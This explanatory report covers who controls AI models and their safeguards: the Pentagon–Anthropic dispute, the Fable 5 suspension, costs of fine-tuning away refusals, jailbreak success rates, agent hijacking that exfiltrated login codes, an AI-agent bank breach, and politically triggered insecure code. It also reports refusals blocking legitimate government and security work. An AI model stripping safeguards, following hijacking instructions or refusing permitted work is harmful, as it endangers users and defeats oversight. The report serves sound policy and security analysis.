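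The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could interfere remotely. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a memo of 2 March in which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also feared hidden backdoors and "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On 17 March he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

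Anthropic answered with a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Ramasamy explained that Anthropic's part in deployment ends once it gives the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The delivered model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it, shut it down or see what people type into it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and cloud companies and the Pentagon test the replacement before anyone uses it. The government version has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic's bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in an April appeal brief the company denied having any "kill switch".

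Anthropic had an interest in saying all this, but the government submitted nothing to rebut it. In a second declaration, on 24 March, Michael dropped the claim about a shutdown and wrote only about the risk in updates. The government's lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, pointed out that many technology suppliers could slip something unwanted into an update.

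Although Claude is a closed model, Anthropic had no more technical control over the Pentagon's copy than DeepSeek has over a copy of R1 on an office server. A developer's power to interfere with a running model depends much more on who operates the computers than on whether the public can download the weights. The ordinary commercial version of Claude, by contrast, has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block a request as it happens.

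The Pentagon had a better argument about what Anthropic does before delivery. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this. Judge Lin found no evidence in the record that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with the fix. But the agency had still needed Anthropic's help to do its work.

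The federal appeals court in Washington gave such refusals much more weight in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026). Two of the three judges upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. They relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into the model, and noted that these restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. They also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Judge Lin had read that episode differently. In her account, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop it, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

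The courts were also applying different laws. The law in Judge Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She took this to mean covert acts, which excludes a company that openly insists on its contract terms. The law before the appeals court refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority considered Anthropic's conduct and not its motives. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court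 probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

None of these rulings supports the idea that a developer can remotely turn off a model on a customer's computers. The appeals court was concerned with behaviour that a developer trains into a model and terms that it writes into a contract. R1 also comes with behaviour that its developer chose, but its licence imposes no restrictions on use, and the user can retrain it.

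### Why everyone lost access to Fable

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government cut off foreigners' access to both. Americans lost access too, although the episode is sometimes remembered as the time Europe lost access, and the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes a suspension for "non-US users". The two were the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

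Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes the order's terms. The company received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

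The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had used prompts to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic tested other models and reported that several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities. These included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an order to Anthropic could not affect.

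Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted the bypass to look minor and said the government's letter gave no specifics. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might have had more to do with the administration's hostility to Anthropic than with foreign users. The dates are more certain. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

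Fable returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which Anthropic had trained in collaboration with the government. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stopped more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test them before a broad release. The order had only cut off access, but it gave the government a strong bargaining position, which led to changes in the service for users in every country.

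European customers could not have avoided this by renting Fable from another company, because AWS, Google and Microsoft also had to wait for Anthropic to restore it on their platforms. Published weights would have protected customers better, though not completely. If Beijing ordered DeepSeek to cut off foreigners, R1 would keep running on AWS. But Washington could order AWS to stop offering it, and customers who relied on AWS would lose it as quickly as they lost Fable.

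A model on the customer's own machines takes longer to remove, even when the customer wants it gone. After Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude from their systems, which nobody outside could do for them.

### Would Beijing cut off its best models?

A week after Fable returned, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that China appeared to be "edging toward" restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, as Washington had just done. The talks about doing so were only rumoured. On 17 July China's leader, Xi Jinping, gave a speech in Shanghai that encouraged "open source and openness", which some people took as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Xi's next point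 was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and Webster thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. It had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so its officials presumably found the risks acceptable. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, and they undercut expensive American models. Webster doubts that Beijing would stop them out of fear that dissidents would use the models, because the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity and the state watches the Chinese internet closely. Beijing seems more likely to act if a model is good enough at hacking to threaten Chinese interests. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy quoted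 by Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post, also thinks China may come to find its strongest models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

One way Beijing could restrict overseas access is to order companies to block foreigners from their apps and APIs. If a startup's contract-summary tool used DeepSeek's API, the tool would stop working until the startup found another host for the same weights or changed models. People who already ran the weights themselves would be unaffected. The order would also reduce the foreign data that reaches China.

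Alternatively, Beijing could forbid companies to publish the weights of new models. Apps and APIs could carry on as before, and every copy already downloaded would still work. The ban would affect those who build on Chinese weights and expect a better version every few months. Cursor, for example, could keep the model it built on Kimi K2.5 but would have to base the next one on something else. Companies that self-hosted would gradually fall behind, and some might move to the Chinese hosted service to get the newest model. Beijing could then gain access to their prompts.

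Beijing could also tell a developer to delete its official download pages, including those on foreign sites. Other people could keep publishing their copies of R1, but users could no longer check them against the official page. An organisation that depends on a Chinese model therefore has a further reason to save the official weights while they are available.

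## Who can remove a model's safeguards?

An organisation that saves a model's official weights also gets the refusals the developer trained into them. It does not get the filters, monitoring and account checks on the developer's website, because these are separate programs that run on the developer's computers.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, used both kinds of protection for GLM-5.3, which it presented in August 2026. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the company added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. People who download GLM-5.3 get the trained refusals but not the screening or monitoring.

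### Inside the weights and around them

To train a model to refuse harmful requests, a developer gives it many such requests and adjusts its weights until it tends to decline them. The model usually keeps the knowledge it would need to comply. Its tendency to decline is stored in the weights, like everything else it has learned, so more training can remove it. Anyone who has the weights and can pay for the computing can do this without the developer knowing.

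A filter, such as the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable, can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. The host decides whether to run it. Users of a hosted service can try to word a request to get past the filter, but they cannot switch it off. Someone who self-hosts has no filter unless they install one.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Who can remove it |
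|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Anyone who holds the weights |
| Filters on requests and answers | On the host's computers | The host |
| Monitoring and account bans | On the host's computers | The host |
| Fixes for newly found weaknesses | On the host's computers, or in a new version of the weights | The host; anyone with the old weights can ignore the new version |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | In the weights, as a gap | Anyone who holds the weights and can supply what is missing |

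Some models have few refusals to remove. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI (2026) rated its safeguards as mixed and found that they allowed it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 to write exploits would have had little reason to pay for retraining.

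### What removal costs

In October 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained the largest chat version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 for less than $200 on a single graphics processor. Afterwards the model refused about 1% of the prompts in two collections of harmful requests, and it did about as well as before on general tests. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025), published within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, reported that its researchers could also remove that model's refusals and still get answers of the same quality.

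Cutting GLM-5.3's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6% costs an estimated $4,400, according to the House report on Chinese models, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The article credits NIST (CAISI's parent body) and an AI developer with the finding that GLM-5.3 can build exploits, but it names no source for the refusal figures, so it is unclear who ran that test.

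Anthropic is the more likely source, because it published an analysis of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about that analysis, instead puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards at about $1,200. The two figures may cover different amounts of work. Removal probably costs between $1,000 and $5,000. The House Homeland Security Committee gives the cost as "a few thousand dollars in compute" in its foreword.

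Bot Mutiny also does not say which requests the testers used, how many they tried, or whether the altered model was still as good at hacking. The last omission is important because careless retraining can damage a model's abilities along with its refusals. Tests in both the 2023 and 2025 experiments found little or no such damage, so it would be surprising if GLM-5.3 had become useless, but the refusal rates alone do not rule that out.

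Anthropic also tested how easily an attacker could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards without removing them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against "safeguarded" Claude models. A model can refuse 95% of plainly worded harmful requests and still comply with slightly cleverer ones, so both results can be right. The tests suggest that many attackers would not need to spend the $4,400 to remove the refusals. Removing them would mostly help someone who wants the model to work for hours unattended, since a single refusal could stop the job.

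Removing a model's safeguards seems to cost more than it did in 2023, but the altered model can do much more. Llama 2 could write abusive messages and unreliable instructions. Anthropic had GLM-5.3 attack software in sealed test environments, and Vonk reports that the model built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier, succeeded 56 times. In another test, a researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

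Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's, so it has an interest in this comparison. CAISI, which sells no models, also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking in an assessment published on 17 September.

People also have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse. Security staff have to find flaws to fix them, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too. The security firm Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for advanced security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). SaferAI could not finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing.

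### Why nobody can recall a release

Zhipu could take down GLM-5.3's download page and publish a safer version, but attackers would have no reason to switch from the copies they already have. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) contrasts this loss of control with Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The same thing happens if a developer accidentally loses control of its weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later someone posted the files on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. A closed model's filters would also be useless against a thief who had its weights.

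Developers can at least delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights at first, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed no Chinese lab had publicly done this before. While only Z.ai ran the model, the company could monitor how people used it and correct mistakes for everyone at once. A delay also gives software makers time to fix flaws that the model can find. But by the end of September anyone could download GLM-5.3, and Z.ai could no longer count on its filters or monitoring to stop misuse.

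Developers can also test for the worst case before they publish a model's weights. In August 2025, before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They found it still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time, and OpenAI cited the result in its decision to publish. Developers who run such a test assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, so the test is more realistic than one of the model as released. However, it does not cover better retraining methods developed later or tools that people later connect to the model.

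### What a host can do about misuse

Users of hosted services can also get around safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something it would otherwise refuse. CAISI has found DeepSeek's models especially vulnerable to jailbreaks. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies examples and the host trains a private version of the model on them. The customer can use that version but never receives the weights.

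Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even on a closed model. In October 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to get GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests. They needed only ten training examples and spent less than 20 cents. They also found that harmless training data could weaken refusals, though less, so a customer might do this by accident. More than a year later, *Illusory Safety* reported that fine-tuning could still easily remove the guardrails of models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. On these results alone, closed models look no safer than R1.

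But the host still controls the altered model and can delete it, close the customer's account, screen future training examples or stop offering fine-tuning. It can also search its logs for other customers who did the same and pass what it finds to the police. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the host can add a filter that protects all its users the same day. A developer that publishes weights can add the filter to its own hosted service, but people who run their own copies of the model can decline to use it.

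The host first has to notice the misuse, which is difficult if it keeps no logs or if an attacker spreads the work across several accounts. If the host closes an attacker's account, the attacker can open another or buy access through a reseller. The host also cannot take back answers it has already given, such as a working exploit. And new filters block some legitimate work, as Fable's did. Still, the attacker has to keep finding ways past the host's defences, whereas someone with a downloaded model only has to remove its refusals once.

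Third-party hosts vary in how much protection they add. If an American cloud company runs GLM-5.3, it gets the refusals trained into the weights but none of Z.ai's screening or monitoring. It can add its own, which may be stricter or looser than Z.ai's. It could also retrain the weights and sell access to a version that rarely refuses. Customers have to ask the host which protections apply, because they can't tell from the model's name.

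### When the developer drops its own safeguards

A developer can make a version of its model without safeguards, so it does not have to break them. Zhao and Dong (2025) write in *Jinx* that leading AI companies widely use models that never refuse as internal tools for testing. If a supposedly safe model gives the same harmful answer as one of these, the developer knows its safety training has failed. Outside researchers have had little access to such models, so Zhao and Dong modified popular open-weight models to answer every request.

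Developers also choose different protections for different customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. This can be sensible, since a hospital's security team and an anonymous user do not need the same limits. But a test of the public version may then not show what other customers can do.

On a hosted service, a developer can loosen a filter without announcing it, and users may not notice unless they send a request that the filter used to block. If the developer publishes new weights with weaker refusals, outsiders can compare them with the old ones. Developers can also leave safeguards out from the start, for instance by using distillation to copy another model's abilities without its refusals.

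### Can safeguards survive retraining?

Some researchers have tried to train refusals that later training cannot easily remove. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues described a method that exposed a model to simulated tampering during training so that it would learn to resist. They reported that the model's safeguards held through hundreds of steps of hostile retraining, where each step is a small adjustment of the weights. Later that year a team led by Xiangyu Qi and Boyi Wei re-examined this and similar work and found that small changes to the attack could defeat protections that had looked strong. The team warned that such tests can easily mislead people about how durable a safeguard is.

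A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Retraining can't uncover knowledge that a model never learned, so an attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, they first used software to filter out biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

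The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to undo the protection by training the models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

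This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can remain useful after the developer has lost control of the weights. But the models had about a hundredth as many parameters as R1, and larger ones may learn more from the dangerous text that a filter misses. The researchers also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave the model a search tool that could find it. An attacker with the right documents would therefore get some help from the model without retraining it.

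Filtering would probably work less well against hacking than against biological weapons. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is specialised, and a model can do most jobs without it. But writing and repairing software requires knowledge of how software fails, which is also most of what is needed to write an exploit. Removing that material would make the model worse at programming, one of its main uses.

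Only the developer can filter a model's training data, and it has to do so before training. Nobody can now apply this method to the copies of R1 or GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded. A developer that plans to publish weights has more reason to filter training data than one that keeps them private, because a closed model's host can still rely on filters in its service.

### The South Korean bank breaches

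From late September to early October 2026, an attacker using AI agents broke into several South Korean financial firms. By 9 October, at least nine banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local reports, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). Shinhan Bank said its breach affected about 25,000 customers. The breach exposed their names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). Yegaram Savings Bank reported a breach affecting 40,000 people, KB Kookmin reported 119 affected customers, and Hana reported 89.

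The American security firm CrowdStrike linked the attacks to a tool called ARTEX in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October. A Chinese security engineer had published ARTEX earlier in the year for penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. ARTEX is an agent without a model of its own, so its user has to connect it to one. This attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, according to Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026).

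In its foreword, the House committee calls the breaches "an early warning" and notes that a DeepSeek model powered the tool. This immediately follows the passage about stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's public weights for a few thousand dollars, so a reader could easily conclude that the attacker had downloaded a DeepSeek model and removed its refusals.

The available evidence suggests that the attacker used a hosted service instead. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as writing that the attacker "likely accessed DeepSeek via the likely LLM API proxy/reseller". Such a reseller takes a customer's requests and gets answers from a model that it or someone else runs. CrowdStrike's statement is an informed judgement and not an established fact, but nothing in the press coverage suggests that the attacker ran or altered any weights.

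The attacker could therefore have done all this without retraining anything. An ordinary API customer cannot change a model's refusals unless the operator offers fine-tuning, so the model probably either did not refuse such requests in the first place or complied because of how they were worded. Coker reports that the attacker's server held a Chinese-language prompt with instructions for how a model should carry out penetration testing. A model given such a prompt can do little to check whether the bank has agreed to the test.

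It also means that some company could have intervened. CrowdStrike's wording leaves open whether the reseller forwarded requests to DeepSeek or ran the weights itself. If it forwarded them, DeepSeek could have screened them, searched its logs or cut off the reseller, though it might have had trouble picking out one attacker, since a reseller can send many customers' requests through the same account. If the reseller ran the weights itself, DeepSeek would not have seen the requests, and only the reseller or its cloud provider could have intervened.

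Published weights still matter, because an attacker who loses access to one host can look for another or download a model. But the case is better evidence that hosts need to watch for misuse than that criminals are stripping safeguards from downloaded models. A ban on downloading Chinese weights would not have stopped this attacker from sending requests to a reseller.

Headlines about the case also named Claude, a name as ambiguous here as "DeepSeek". The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can run with other companies' models. Some sessions used GLM-5.3 or the American model Grok 4.6, and Bot Mutiny points out that the reporting does not say which model the other sessions used. Anthropic could have seen and blocked requests sent to a Claude model, but probably not those sent to GLM-5.3 on someone else's computers.

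In one session, the attacker asked for help finding Telegram groups that trade in Korean data. In another, they asked for a résumé giving a location in Guangdong province and an age of 26, which conflicted with a birth date they had entered earlier. CrowdStrike learned this from folders the attacker had left open on the internet. Police have not confirmed the attacker's identity. The press reports do not mention any model host noticing the attacks as they happened.

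After news of the breaches, ARTEX's developer closed the source code and stopped updating it. English and Korean versions based on the earlier code are still available.

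## Can downloaded weights harm the people who run them?

The attacker in South Korea used a model to harm other people. But some of the behaviours that DeepSeek trained into R1's weights could harm the people who run the model, such as an office that uses it on its own server to summarise contracts.

A model has weak security if strangers can easily get it to work against its user. It has a built-in bias if it slants its answers, or refuses to give them, on some subjects because of how its developer trained it. It has a backdoor if someone trained it to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Self-hosting removes none of these, because they are all in the weights. They imply different things about the developer, though. Weak security may only mean that the developer spent little on safety training, and bias can come from obeying a censorship law, but someone has to plant a backdoor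 on purpose. (Malicious code that runs when a model loads is a separate problem, since it comes from the files around the weights.)

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The best-known evidence is an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that CAISI published on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation compared R1, an update called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the 19 benchmarks, 13 measured performance, but the results on security and politics matter more to someone deciding whether to run the weights.

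In CAISI's hijacking tests, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on the American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. Hijacked agents in the simulation sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and sent users' login credentials to the attacker. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

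Even a 4% success rate is unsafe. If each email independently had a 4% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 98% chance of getting at least one code.

CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, and R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters little to an office where only trusted staff use the model, but more to a company that runs a public chatbot on its own copy, because strangers could get the chatbot to write scams in the company's name.

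On political questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The rates were still fairly low. Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the vendors' APIs. CAISI must have used hosted versions of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, because their developers have never published the weights, but the claim is true of the DeepSeek models. The weaknesses CAISI found in the DeepSeek models are therefore in the files that anyone can download, and people who run those files on their own computers get the weaknesses too. The results are not evidence about what DeepSeek does with the data of people who use its app.

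### Was the evaluation fair?

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford called the evaluation a "hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He makes "uncensored" models, so he has a stake in people's freedom to run and alter weights, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

One criticism of CAISI's evaluation is that it blurred the differences between DeepSeek's own service, copies on trusted hosts and copies that people run themselves. The tests did not do this, since CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself. But NIST's summary warns of risks to "application developers, consumers and U.S. national security" without explaining which arrangement creates which risk or mentioning that the tests involved no DeepSeek server. A reader who already believed that DeepSeek's models send data to China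 could easily take the summary as confirmation.

Hartford also correctly points out that CAISI found no backdoor, spyware or theft of data by the models. NIST's summary doesn't allege any. He invites readers to run the weights, watch their network traffic and see that nothing leaves the machine. This test works for a model that only chats, but it doesn't address the hijacking result.

He is wrong to complain that CAISI tested no other open models, since it tested gpt-oss, which is open-weight. He calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" in the same essay. His criticism of the range of comparison is stronger, because CAISI included no Llama or Mistral model. NIST's summary also gives only combined figures for the American models, so it does not show how gpt-oss did alone.

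In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI says that in its security tests it left the operators' safeguards switched on for closed American models and added none to the Chinese ones. If it did the same in 2025, some of the gap came from filters rather than training, and the comparison exaggerates how much worse the DeepSeek weights themselves are. A business choosing between an unfiltered copy of R1 and OpenAI's API would still want this comparison, but a host could close part of the gap by putting good filters around R1.

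Outsiders could not repeat some of CAISI's tests because the benchmarks were private. Keeping questions secret stops developers from training on the answers, but it also requires readers to trust a government body whose department was promoting American AI. On political bias, readers have other evidence as well. Nearly four months earlier, China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) had cited data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled version DeepSeek had released. The model often answered sensitive questions about China with stock phrases like those in state media.

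Hartford objects that CAISI didn't look for American bias in American models. He is right that its test cannot show which models are more biased overall, but it can still detect that DeepSeek's models lean towards the Chinese government's claims, which is useful to anyone who wants to use them for research on China.

### Do other Chinese models have the same problems?

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a supporter of the evaluation who said it confirmed that "PRC models are easier to subvert", but CAISI had tested only three models, all from one company. By August 2026 CAISI had published four more evaluations of Chinese models, the last with Britain's AI Security Institute, though most did not repeat the tests relevant here.

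| Model | Published | Gave hijacking results? | Gave results on political narratives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No | No |

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had. CAISI downloaded its weights and ran them as an agent with access to made-up emails, calendars and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, chose the most effective one for each situation, and never hijacked the model. CAISI then used software that repeatedly generated new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the closed American models, which ran with their operators' safeguards.

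The tests may have differed between 2025 and 2026, so the scores are hard to compare directly. Still, GLM-5.2 shows that a Chinese developer can publish weights that resist the usual attacks. Weak security is not inherent to Chinese models, and self-hosting does not cause it.

A good score against known attacks also doesn't show that a model will resist new ones. NIST describes earlier hijacking tests, published in January 2025, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the most resistant models. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated offices, banks and travel services. Attacks written specially for the model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Attackers can practise in private on any weights they can download, but not on a hosted model whose operator watches for repeated attempts.

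A model's political bias can depend on the language of the question. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, about as many as R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish and Arabic. An American company could test such a model thoroughly in English and still miss most of the bias that its Chinese-speaking customers would see.

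The evaluations that the table marks "No" twice had other purposes. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers ability and cost. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and the September assessment of GLM-5.3 that Fasano and colleagues cite both cover how well the model can attack others. The two institutes published the Kimi K3 results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so the testers can't have used a public download.

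People have drawn broader conclusions from these reports than the tests support. In June 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that "DeepSeek-based agents" were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions, but CAISI had measured this for a single model that was already a year old. In August, CNAS (2026) described the safeguards of Chinese models as "consistently weak" and credited CAISI's five reports with finding deep ideological alignment with the Communist Party. Only two of the five gave results on political narratives, and CAISI had called GLM-5.2's safeguards and security "mixed". Anyone choosing a model needs the results for that model and version. CAISI, which NIST now calls CAISSI, has published no hijacking or political results for many of the models that companies currently use.

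### Politically sensitive prompts and insecure code

Bias can also affect work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) describes tests in which researchers asked R1 to write software for different customers. The post first explains that "DeepSeek" can mean a company, several models, an app or an API. CrowdStrike tested the full R1 from its raw weights so that no filter on DeepSeek's service could affect the results.

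The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. They added irrelevant details to the model's instructions, such as that the code was for a financial institution, or that the customer was in Tibet. They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these details, which produced 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model scored the code for security flaws. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that the scoring model had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

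Without the added details, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare gives 16% for one of the Western open models in the study, so R1 was not unusually bad. When CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severely vulnerable code rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50% relative to the baseline, which is about eight more flawed answers in every hundred.

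Each combination produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure represents about 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. CrowdStrike chose this example from more than a hundred combinations, some of which will have scored high partly by luck, so the true effect for that customer is probably smaller than reported. However, CrowdStrike also found statistically significant increases for mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Chance seems unlikely to explain increases on the very subjects that Chinese censors care about. Repeating the study with a different way of scoring the code would help check whether the political words also affected the scoring model.

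In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. R1 built pages for signing up and managing users, but the application never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less serious.

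R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. It often planned the code in detail in its visible reasoning, then refused in one line. This is a trained refusal that nobody can operate from outside, although CrowdStrike calls it an "intrinsic kill switch". The smaller R1 model built on Llama often showed even stronger biases than the full one, so people who run a distilled model on a laptop are still exposed to them.

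CrowdStrike doesn't know why the code got worse and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. China requires public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training a model to follow such rules might teach it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things in general. Researchers have seen a similar effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in other models that behaved badly in unrelated tasks after being trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. If this is the cause here, the insecure code is an accidental result of censorship.

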